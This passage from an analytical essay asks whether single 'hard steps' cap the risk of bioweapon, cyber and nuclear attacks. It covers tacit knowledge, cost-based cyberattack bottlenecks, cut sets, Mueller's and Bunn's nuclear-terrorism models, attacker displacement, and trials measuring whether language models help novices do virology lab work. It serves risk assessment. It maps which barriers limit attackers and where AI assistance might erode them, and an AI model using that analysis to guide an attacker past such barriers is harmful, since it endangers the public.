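Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has developed this idea furthest. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive and rarely produces the expected results, however much a programme spends. She attributes much of the difficulty to tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in an article of the same name, finds that such intangible factors held back South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo as they did larger programmes. Secrecy adds to the difficulty by restricting the sharing of knowledge.

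The main example in Ouagrham-Gormley's more recent article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a Soviet weapon designed at one institute and sent to another site for production. The second site had detailed protocols and samples, yet took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the original institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years. These were professionals with state support, so the case is good evidence that written instructions were not enough. It is weaker evidence that the obstacle was binding, since they eventually succeeded.

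She also argues that some of the necessary knowledge is spread across a team. It tends to disappear when the team breaks up. And a programme has to make its stages work together, so someone competent at each stage may still fail to combine them.

The need to make the stages fit together complicates the counterfactual test, because most lists of steps don't include it as a separate item. An analyst who assumes every other step is solved may unknowingly assume this problem is solved too. The mistake is harmless when setting a ceiling on the risk, because it overstates the actor's ability. But the analyst could also test each stage in turn, find that none binds, and conclude that the whole pathway is easier than it is. Ouagrham-Gormley warns against judging any new technology by its effect on one stage, though whether AI can pass on tacit skill is a separate question.

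### One decisive obstacle or several layers

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed denied that any single technical hard step would currently block all attempts at epidemic terrorism, or that attempts would be certain to succeed if such a step disappeared. Many preferred a "Swiss cheese" picture, in which several imperfect barriers stand one behind another and an attacker has to find a hole in each.

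Taken literally, this does not rule out a binding step. A step that stops 99% of attempts does not block them all, but it still caps the chance of success at 1%. The picture does suggest a different distribution of difficulty, though. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past each of four barriers. The chance of getting past all four is about 0.8%, as low as many binding steps would make it, but no single barrier caps it below 30%. If AI removed two of the barriers, the chance would rise to 9%, and if it removed three, to 30%. If one barrier instead let through only 1% of attempts, the chance could not exceed 1% while that barrier remained. Today's attack statistics would look much the same in both cases, even though AI would affect the risk very differently.

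Righetti's own ratings show how little evidence there is for choosing between them. He rates two tasks as hard: identifying a pathogen that could cause an epidemic and doing the laboratory work. For both, he reports medium agreement among experts and limited evidence. He rates obtaining materials without detection as medium difficulty, with high agreement and somewhat better evidence. So the least is known about the two tasks that someone relying on a hard step would most want to cite.

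Those who think hands-on skill is decisive can accept that there are several barriers, but they would say that lack of skill explains why most people fail at several of them. If so, the barriers are far from independent, and multiplying average success rates would overstate how well they protect against experts. Righetti's estimated laboratory success rates differ two-hundredfold between his most and least skilled groups, which fits this view, although the estimates partly reflect such beliefs. People who emphasise intent could also accept that there are several barriers, since their claim is mainly about how many attackers ever test them.

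### Different actors, different binding steps

Specifying the actor resolves some of the disagreement. For a novice, laboratory skill is a plausible binding step, since Righetti puts the success rate at 1% or less for anyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology.

A trained biologist has around a 20% chance of completing the same step, which is too high for the step to be binding by any standard suited to a catastrophe. If this person is unlikely to cause an epidemic, there must be another reason, perhaps the choice of pathogen, the difficulty of working unnoticed for months, or that very few such people want to. START finds that sophisticated non-state use or pursuit of biological agents is extremely uncommon and limited to criminal activity involving insiders. We would expect this if insiders had the ability but seldom the motive, but there are too few cases to establish that explanation.

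A funded group can hire specialists and buy equipment, so it may escape the limits of any one person's training, but it also has problems of organisation and secrecy. Aum Shinrikyo had money and educated members and still apparently failed at the start. For a state, Cross and Carus argue that the main limit is whether it decides to have a programme at all, though they also find that only the Soviet Union and the United States developed the capability to disseminate biological agents on a large scale. Because those two countries succeeded, no technical step is binding for every state.

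A claim that "the laboratory work is the bottleneck" may therefore be true of the most numerous actors and false of the most dangerous.

### Measuring cyberattacks by cost

Researchers can study many completed cyberattacks in detail, so they can look for the hard steps in past cases. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls these steps bottlenecks, meaning phases that present the attacker with significant hurdles. It divides an attack into seven phases, beginning with reconnaissance of the target and weaponisation (preparing the malicious tool) and ending with the attacker carrying out their aim. The researchers selected seven typical kinds of attack from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and other records of incidents, then looked for the bottlenecks in them using detailed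 reconstructions of past breaches.

To check the results, the researchers recruited ten offensive security experts from Google and selected thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many working days and how much money each phase would require from a Google cyber expert of median skill working without AI. The experts gave ranges and rated their confidence, and a second expert reviewed or commented on each case. The researchers converted working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

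Weaponisation reached that level in nine of the thirteen cases and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance reached it in seven and took 19%. The averages are sensitive to single cases. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without SolarWinds, a large espionage operation discovered in 2020.

A version of the counterfactual test also works with cost data. If weaponisation accounts for 36% of an attack's cost, making every other phase free would still leave 36% of the original cost, so help with those phases can make the attack at most about 2.8 times cheaper. Weaponisation therefore sets a minimum cost for the attack, much as a hard step's success rate sets a maximum on the overall chance of success. Whether that minimum stops an attacker depends on their budget. Weaponisation cost about $200,000 on average, which would deter most individuals but no government.

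A bottleneck in this sense need not be a binding step. If the cost were spread evenly over seven phases, each would take about 14%, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. Anyone who pays may reliably complete an expensive phase, while nearly every novice may fail at a cheap one. All thirteen attacks took place, and the team chose them for their impact, so they show what a major attack costs but not where less successful attackers gave up. This gap is the opposite of the one that censoring creates.

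The method is still useful for its purpose of finding the phases where AI could save attackers the most effort and testing models on those. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that putting figures on the hurdles is "subjective and context-dependent". Their estimates also describe a skilled employee of one technology company, and for six of the thirteen attacks they began with a single expert's figures.

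## Can an attacker get round the hard step?

A hard step limits the risk of a harm only if every route to the harm passes through it. One way to check this is to draw the routes as a graph and see whether any of them avoids the step.

Suppose a thief wants a painting that a museum keeps in a vault. The thief can enter by the door or the roof, must then open the vault, and can leave by the loading bay or the car park. If we draw each action as a point, with arrows to whatever can come next, there are four routes from start to finish, and all four include opening the vault. Deleting that point removes every route, whereas deleting the door leaves the two that begin on the roof.

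A cut set is a set of steps whose removal leaves no route to the goal. The door and the roof together are a cut set with two elements, and the vault is a single-element cut set. Engineers use the same term in fault-tree analysis, which traces the failure of a system back to the failures of its parts. There, a cut set is a set of failures that together bring the system down, so a single-element cut set is a single point of failure. The two meanings agree if the "system" is the thief's plan, since failing at the vault is enough to defeat it. (An analyst who puts the harm at the top of the tree will use the term for nearly the opposite thing, a set of attacker successes that is enough to cause the harm.)

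Now suppose that once a year a van takes the painting to a restorer. A thief who robs the van doesn't have to enter the building or open the vault. The vault is as hard to open as before, but it is no longer a cut set. An analyst who didn't know about the van would have drawn the first graph and wrongly concluded that the vault was a cut set, because the test covers only the routes that someone has thought of.

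### The arithmetic of a second route

Suppose the vault limits the thief's chance of success to 1% and the van limits it to 3%. For any two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

so the chance of getting the painting by one route or the other is at most 4%. It would be 3.97% if the thief tried both, reached each limit and had independent results. If everyone able to open the vault could also rob the van, it would be 3%. A thief with time for only one attempt would also have at most a 3% chance, by choosing the van.

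Further routes add to the limit in the same way. Twenty routes with ceilings of 1% each could bring the total to as much as 20%, although none of them looks alarming alone. Adding up the ceilings also helps in deciding where to add protection. Making the vault ten times harder to open lowers the limit from 4% to 3.1%, while making the van ten times harder to rob lowers it to 1.3%. If nobody has estimated the chance of success by some third route, the total has no known limit below 100%.

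### Kinds of substitute

An attacker who lacks the skill for a step may be able to use a different method, buy or steal the finished product, or recruit someone who has the skill. These options usually bring new difficulties. A buyer has to find a seller who is neither a fraud nor a police officer. Mueller (2010) points out in *Atomic Obsession* that a group building a nuclear bomb would need recruits who were both highly skilled and completely loyal, and that it might be tempted to accept less skill for the sake of loyalty. An analyst should therefore treat recruitment as a new pathway with its own steps, because deleting the hard step from the old pathway would overstate the risk.

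The attacker may also choose another weapon. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, accepts that an AI model without safeguards could help with several steps towards a biological weapon, but thinks that obtaining the right strain and dispersing it would remain big obstacles. He also asks why an angry loner would bother when he could buy a rifle. The easier option is a good reason to expect few attempts at a biological attack. A shooting does not cause harm comparable to an epidemic, so switching to a rifle does not get round the ceiling that the hard step puts on the risk of such harm. But the people whom the hard step discourages may still kill someone by other means.

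In other cases the lesser harm is still serious. The US National Academies note that sabotaging a nuclear facility or scattering radioactive material presents fewer barriers than acquiring a nuclear bomb. In 2014, an insider sabotaged the Doel 4 power station in Belgium. No radioactive material escaped, but the costs were significant. Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, whom Mauroni quotes, criticise AI companies for focusing on a lone attacker with a pandemic virus. Chemical weapons and biological agents that do not spread from person to person could still kill many people, and they require different technical steps, so a hard step in making such a virus does not limit those harms. Righetti also warns that his estimates cover one narrow pathway and that others need separate analysis.

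### Methods and functions

The number of substitutes for a step depends partly on how the analyst describes it. If the step is described as a method, such as "open the vault", a thief can get round it by robbing the van carrying the painting. A step defined by its function, such as "get hold of the painting" or "obtain the material by any means", generally has fewer substitutes because the definition already includes most of them. Opening the vault and robbing the van are both ways to get hold of the painting, which every successful thief must do.

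The broader step is also easier, since an attacker can complete it by any of the methods it covers, so its ceiling has to allow for them all. If the definition is broadened too far, it becomes useless. Getting hold of the painting, for example, is the whole crime, so the ceiling for that step is just an estimate of the total risk.

A hard step makes a harm nearly impossible only if attackers cannot do without that step and almost never succeed at it. An analyst can easily draw this conclusion wrongly after seeing that one method almost always fails and that the function it serves is indispensable. Attackers may be able to perform the same function by another method that succeeds more often.

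### Nuclear terrorism

Nuclear terrorism is probably the strongest candidate for a harm with a hard step that no attacker can avoid. A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated, says a terrorist group cannot make this material. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, takes the danger much more seriously, but his model does not include manufacture either. Even stealing a finished bomb means obtaining the fissile material inside it, so "obtain fissile material" is a single-element cut set. But the material already exists in many places, and a group might steal or buy it.

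Mueller lists twenty hurdles in what most analysts consider the most likely scenario. A group finds poorly secured uranium, corrupts insiders, smuggles the material abroad, assembles a team, builds a device, and delivers and detonates it, all without discovery. If the group has a 50% chance at each hurdle, which Mueller considers absurdly generous, its chance of clearing all twenty is 1 in 1,048,576. At a one-in-three chance per hurdle, which he thinks somewhat more realistic, the group's chance is 1 in 3,486,784,401. Even at 50% per hurdle, a hundred attempts would have less than one chance in ten thousand of producing a single success.

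Mueller considers two other routes. A state could give the group a bomb, which would remove many hurdles, but he thinks it exceedingly unlikely that any state would trust terrorists with one. Stealing a finished bomb would also leave fewer hurdles, but the thieves would have to find one they could reach and defeat its locks. Mueller judges both routes less likely to succeed than the main one, so on his figures they would add little to the total risk.

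Bunn's model has only three stages, but the first contains four alternatives. If a group makes a serious attempt to acquire a bomb or the material for one, the model gives a chance that it will choose each method and a chance that the method will work. His example uses these values:

| Way of acquiring a weapon or material | Chance the group chooses it | Chance it works | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
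| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with help from insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20. Bunn then assumes a 0.4 chance that the group can turn what it has acquired into a working bomb and a 0.7 chance that it can deliver and detonate the bomb. The chance of success per attempt is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or 5.6%. He assumes two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, so he expects 0.6 attempts a year. That gives about a 3.4% chance of a nuclear attack each year and 29% over ten years. Halving both the acquisition success rates and the chance of making a working bomb reduces the ten-year figure to 8%. Bunn presents these values as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own.

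The security analyst Michael Levi is more sceptical of such calculations. According to Mueller, Levi thinks the subject is too complex and poorly understood for most of them to mean much. He does give an example in which a plot faces ten barriers, has an 80% chance of clearing each, and so has only about a 10% chance of success. Levi suggests that even those odds might deter a group, though he still calls nuclear terrorism a genuine possibility. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, contrast his approach with step-by-step models because he treats the defences as one layered system. Mueller credits him with observing that terrorists must succeed at every stage, while the defence needs to succeed only once. This is true of any single route. If there are several routes, the defence must succeed at least once on each, unless it can stop the attacker at a step they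 share.

### Why similar chains gave such different answers

Downes and Hobbs report that expert estimates of the annual chance of nuclear terrorism range from one in three billion to more than one in two, a difference of about nine orders of magnitude. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the low one is Mueller's estimate per attempt and the high one is the political scientist Graham Allison's estimate for a whole decade. At Bunn's rate of six attempts per decade, correcting for this would reduce the difference by less than one order of magnitude.

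Mueller's and Bunn's estimates differ mostly because they use different numbers of factors and assign them different values. Mueller's twenty hurdles would give Bunn's 5.6% if a group had about an 87% chance of clearing each one, and Bunn's three stages would give Mueller's one in a million if the chance at each were about 1%. At Levi's illustrative 80%, the twenty hurdles would give about 1.2%, roughly twelve thousand times Mueller's result at 50%. Few people could justify choosing 50%, 80% or 87% over the other two for a hurdle such as keeping a team of conspirators loyal.

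The length of the list is also partly arbitrary. Mueller remarks that one of his hurdles could as easily have been three. Splitting it and giving each part a 50% chance would have divided his estimate by four, although the task would have been the same. He says that most of the hurdles give an attacker less than a 50% chance, so his case does not rest only on their number. But his extremely low estimates come from multiplying so many factors, since none of the twenty is smaller than one in three.

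The hurdles also overlap more than Mueller allows. About half of them require that nobody notices the plot or informs on it, and a group that is unusually good at keeping secrets would be more likely to clear all of these. Mueller grants that some hurdles may be related, but says that even a thousandfold correction to his one in 3.5 billion would leave the odds at one in 3.5 million. If, as an extreme case, ten hurdles are a single test of secrecy with a one-in-three chance of success, the correction is nearly 20,000-fold and the odds become about one in 177,000. That is still very small, so correlation alone does not explain his disagreement with Bunn.

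The historical record does little to show how likely an attempt is to succeed. Bunn counts three to six known attempts by terrorists to acquire nuclear weapons or material in the fifteen years before he wrote. Downes and Hobbs note that his estimates for the black market rest on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained any nuclear material. But even if each attempt had a 20% chance of success, six in a row would fail about a quarter of the time, so the record fits both Bunn's figure and a much lower one. Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can meaningfully put a number on this risk, and that such models are more useful for showing where people disagree.

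Bunn and Mueller both accept that the attacker must obtain fissile material, but they disagree about how low this keeps the chance of success. On Bunn's figures, a group that had solved every other problem would succeed in 20% of attempts, or 30% if it always chose help from insiders. Those rates are far too high for a binding step when the harm is a nuclear explosion in a city. Mueller puts the chance much lower, mainly because it is hard to find material and to keep insiders loyal and silent. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) drew a more modest conclusion from the same hard step. Responding to an estimate of 20% a year, it put the chance about ten times lower because fissile material is so hard to acquire. That would be about 2% a year, close to Bunn's result, and the blog still called it very dangerous.

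### Do attackers switch?

A substitute matters only if attackers would use it. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which evaluates six policies using quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It uses a vector autoregression, which predicts the level of each kind of attack from recent levels of all kinds, and so can detect one kind rising as another falls. It combines this with intervention analysis, which estimates how much the level of each kind of attack changed when a new policy began.

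After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which terrorists held hostages in a building increased. Fortifying embassies reduced such sieges in the long run and increased assassinations. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that he and Sandler expected terrorists to economise on scarce resources as firms do, so that if one kind of attack required more resources, they would move to similar kinds. However, incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings after the metal detectors arrived.

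Fewer attacks do not necessarily mean less harm. According to an article from the NSF, the American science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents but the human toll was greater. Downes and Hobbs make the more modest claim that the attacks that replaced hijackings eventually killed as many civilians.

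This evidence is limited because nobody assigned metal detectors to airports at random, so other changes at about the same time could have affected the results. According to Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review, there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures. The summary states that metal detectors reduce hijackings and describes substitution as a possibility. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, rates airport security as "Promising", but the rating covers only hijackings. It is also unclear how far the case applies to catastrophes. A group that can hijack an aircraft can probably also kidnap someone, but a group that fails to get a nuclear bomb may have no other way to destroy a city.

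Criminologists call this kind of switching "displacement", and evaluations of measures against ordinary crime often find it is only partial. Some offenders move to another place, target or method, while others offend less. For example, when West Germany began fining motorcyclists who rode without helmets, motorcycle theft fell sharply because a thief without a helmet was now conspicuous. Thefts of other vehicles did not rise by nearly as much as motorcycle thefts fell.

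### What partial displacement does to the limit

If an obstacle leads some attackers to switch routes, it can still prevent most of the harm, but the success rate on the obstructed route is no longer a limit on the total risk. Suppose a hundred people a year attempt a harm by a route that works 10% of the time, so that ten succeed on average. A new obstacle cuts the success rate on that route to 0.1%. If all hundred persist with it, the expected number of successes falls to 0.1 a year. If thirty switch to a second route that works 5% of the time, the expected number is 70 × 0.001 + 30 × 0.05 = 1.57. The obstacle still prevents more than four-fifths of the original successes, but the number that remains is nearly sixteen times what it would be if nobody switched, and almost all of those successes come from the second route.

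If a share *d* of attackers switch from a route with ceiling *h*₁ to one with ceiling *h*₂, the average ceiling per attempt becomes (1 − *d*)*h*₁ + *dh*₂. With ceilings of 1% and 30%, the average doubles from 1% to 2% if just one attacker in 29 switches. The attackers who switch may also be the most determined and capable, in which case this average would understate the danger they pose.

A weakness of models such as Bunn's is that the analyst has to supply the chance that a group will choose each route. Downes and Hobbs object that a model should calculate these probabilities, because they depend on the group's whole strategy and on what the defenders do. *The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes game models in which the government sets its defences and terrorists then choose their attacks in response.

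Based on his own figures, if guards made theft with insider help impossible but three groups in ten still tried it, the chance of acquiring material would fall from 20% to 11%, a reduction of 45%. If those groups went to the black market instead, the chance would fall only to 17%, a reduction of 15%.

Defenders can reduce this problem by protecting something that several routes share. Much of the material on the black market would come from thefts, so better security at the original stockpiles would hinder buyers as well as thieves. Bunn considers upgrades that halve the success rates of both kinds of theft, cut the success rate of black-market purchases by 40%, and deter a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk in his example falls from 29% to 14%. Switching routes would not undo this reduction, because even for a group that always chose its best route, the chance of acquiring material would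 halve from 30% to 15%.

The upgrades would have to cover the weakest sites, since thieves would look for those. Bunn therefore thinks that the number of sites matters more than the quantity of material at each, and that a site with enough for a thousand bombs poses little more risk than one with enough for ten. He also warns that attackers may respond to better security by recruiting more people, buying better weapons and improving their tactics. Those changes would make the protected route easier for them, so they would not need another.

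## Can AI make the hard step easier, directly or indirectly?

Even if every route to a harm passes through the hard step, AI may make that step easier. It can help directly by explaining what to do, working out what went wrong, or running a machine that does the work. It can also help indirectly, for example by improving the inputs to the step or the skill of the people who attempt it. Testers can measure direct help by giving people the same task with and without AI, but this kind of test may miss indirect help.

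### Indirect help

Suppose testers ask two groups, each of a hundred novices, to make a tall vase on a potter's wheel, and give only one group an AI adviser. Everyone has the same clay, the same drawing and a single try, and one person in each group succeeds. The adviser seems useless at the wheel, but there are at least five ways it could still help someone who wanted a vase.

AI could help people choose and prepare clay that is easier to shape. The test doesn't measure this help because the testers supplied the clay. If they had supplied the best clay anyone could prepare, the success rate would already have included the gain. A ceiling should therefore assume that the earlier steps go as well as possible, not just that they succeed.

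The adviser could also suggest a vase that takes less skill to make, perhaps a shorter one with thicker walls. The testers measured how hard it is to make the vase in their drawing, but someone who only wants to put flowers in water can make a different one.

A single try also gives no chance to learn from failure. Suppose the adviser can tell from each collapse what went wrong, and the chance of success is multiplied by 1.5 after every failure. The first try has a 1% chance of success, but a tenth try, after nine failures, has a 38% chance. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is then about 73%, compared with 9.6% without any learning.

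The adviser might find a professional potter and manage the order, and then the novice's skill would no longer matter. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. It thinks they may help threat actors coordinate their work and adapt when circumstances change, even if the underlying science stays as hard as before.

Finally, the adviser may make pottery look easy enough that more people take it up, which increases the number of attempts. They might include a retired potter who had not thought it worth the trouble and whose chance of success is far above 1%.

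### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of direct AI help in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and set them five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

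The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, but staff told them only what result to achieve and gave them no technical training. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

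Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the trial gives little information about the size of any effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The team planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the observed rates, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

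Because the planned comparison was so weak, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no benefit and even a lower success rate with AI, but the model gives an 86% probability that AI helped. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for each task in the chain.

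The clearest signs that AI helped were in the intermediate steps. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The trial ended too soon to show whether more time would have turned this progress into completed sequences or whether both groups would have got stuck at the same point.

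The trial is good evidence that the chat models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks. It also makes a very large average effect on individual tasks unlikely, but it cannot rule out a doubling. Even a small effect would not mean that the risk is small, because nine of the 153 participants (about 6%) completed the core tasks, most of them without AI, and a step that stops only 94% of novices would not be binding for a catastrophe.

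However, an attacker's chance of success could be higher or lower than 6%. The organisers made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to join them into one continuous project. But participants could not study outside the sessions, and a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks with newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

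### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, explains its weak effect in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* by saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". If that was the main problem, better models could remove it even if people's manual skills didn't improve.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial. It looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose components, a step they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right components and 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many of the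 56 had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%.

This figure is probably too high for the whole group, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Still, if all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for this task had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The reanalysis reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with those models, so the size of the improvement for novices is unknown.

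A large effect in the laboratory need not raise the total risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This makes sense if novices account for only part of the present risk. For example, if they account for a quarter of it, multiplying that quarter by five and leaving the rest unchanged would double the total. By the chain rule, a second hard step elsewhere in the pathway would not by itself explain the difference.

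### Can words replace practice?

The trial bears on an older dispute about tacit knowledge. If a hard step depends on tacit knowledge, an AI that only supplies words might never help much. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments have relied too heavily on this idea.

"Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk" examines a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. It uses these cases to identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can describe in words. It then reports conversations with three models from 2024 and judges their guidance for making one virus to be accurate. It concludes that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological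 weapon.

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera responds to such arguments by saying that there is an enormous gap between having instructions and carrying them out. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, where people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing repeatedly under supervision. A novice instructed to handle something gently still does not know how gently. When a culture dies, someone working alone may not find out why for weeks, if ever.

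Brent and McKelvey's evidence is about the quality of the guidance, and Olvera's objection is about what people can do with it, so both could be right. Who asks the questions also matters. Two specialists know what to ask and can recognise a poor answer, whereas the reanalysis of the trial found that the mid-2025 models performed much less robustly when prompts were poor. Few of the trial's novices finished, even though it used newer models than Brent and McKelvey did, which counts against the claim that models could already guide ordinary users through the work. But the trial did not test what novices can do with consistently accurate advice, because many of them did not get such advice.

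The trial also gives some evidence against the sceptics' view. In the internet group, 55% managed to grow cells, although this depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, and the researchers expected it to be difficult without a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that demonstration matters but need not be in person. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar result from a small pilot in 2024. All eight participants did surprisingly well with or without AI, although the tasks were fairly basic.

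Some of the disagreement arises because "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) sorts these skills by how long they take to learn. It estimates that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. By its estimate, learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

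These learning times matter because Righetti estimates that few would-be attackers would persist for years. A skill that takes years to learn would therefore stop nearly all determined attackers unless they could recruit someone who already had it. Few of them would be stopped if the skill took only weeks to learn.

Researchers still disagree about which skills the harmful pathway requires. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest path needs only foundational laboratory skills. Olvera thinks that every step involves small judgements that affect one another, so competence at each separate technique is not enough. The trial cannot settle this disagreement, because its participants did the tasks separately. They also worked alone, so the trial provides no evidence about the knowledge that Ouagrham-Gormley describes as spread across a team.

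### Agents and automated laboratories

If a machine did the work, the attacker's manual skill would matter much less. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory that scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built and reported in *Nature*. A user asks for an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents plan it and operate the instruments. In one demonstration, the system stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

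People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. The paper shows that the person who requests an experiment need not be the one with the expertise, but, as Turner points out, it does not establish that novices could use such a system for dangerous work.

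How far this spreads depends on how easily one laboratory can switch between kinds of work. Olvera notes that existing automated systems serve particular projects and experts have to recalibrate them for each new procedure. But even the most sceptical specialists she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots would eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

Industry has made little progress so far in using AI for hands-on laboratory work. According to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders found that 13% saw AI delivering value in automating workflows and experiments, and just 1% in hands-on laboratory work. These opinions about commercial value are only a rough guide to what the technology can do. The article also describes a commercial laboratory, opened in March 2026, whose AI agent immediately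 prices experiments that customers describe in plain language. Such a service reduces the manual skill a customer needs, but the laboratory must still agree to do the work.

Agents can also remove a barrier unrelated to manual skill, which is the difficulty of using specialised biological programs. With many of these programs, the user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs and interpret its output. The Frontier Model Forum reports recent evaluations in which agents could already do the first parts of this work with several such programs. It recommends testing agents and biological tools in combination, since two systems that each look limited may be able to do more together. Testing only the language model, or only the biological tool with a novice user, would miss this combined ability.

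### How different limits give way

A success rate of 1% looks the same whatever causes it, but the cause affects how quickly AI could change it.

| What makes the step hard | How AI could help | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Reliable answers, corrected mistakes, help with specialist software | Very little, for users who can act on the answers |
| Hands-on skill | Faster learning from failure, machines that do the work | Practice, or experts to set up the machines |
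| Controlled material | Designs that need less of it, better-planned attempts to get it | The need to get it from whoever holds it |
| Physical scale | More efficient designs, better management | Buildings, equipment, power and money |
| Elapsed time | Fewer wasted tries, several tries at once | Processes that run at their own pace |
| Human permission | More convincing requests, copies of restricted software | People who check properly and can refuse |

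Lack of information is the limit that language models can most easily remove, so a step that is hard only for that reason is a poor basis for expecting the risk to stay limited. But the reason a step is hard is easy to misjudge. In the DNA task, about half of the participants who requested materials were working from a wrong choice, although on the original count participants had seemed to have the right information and lack the skill.

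Advice should help much less when the hard step is getting guarded materials or building a large physical plant. Even with a perfect plan, producing fissile material requires a facility. But these limits can weaken for reasons that have little to do with AI. Anthropic argues that lower prices, standard kits and easy access to common equipment have made materials less of a bottleneck in biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge in language models, gives a similar answer to the objection that materials and equipment are the true bottleneck. It argues that automation, outsourcing and the growth of amateur laboratories may ease the bottleneck, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get past it.

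These are reasons to expect a change, but neither source measures its size. If the sources are right, a ceiling based on materials could rise even if premise 4 of the weakest-link argument is true, because that premise concerns only what AI does. An analyst relying on such a ceiling would have to watch prices and services as well as AI models.

Better advice may save an attacker time by preventing a mistake that would mean repeating a month of work, but it doesn't make cells grow faster. Even a modest saving may matter, because it leaves time for another attempt before the attacker loses interest or somebody notices.

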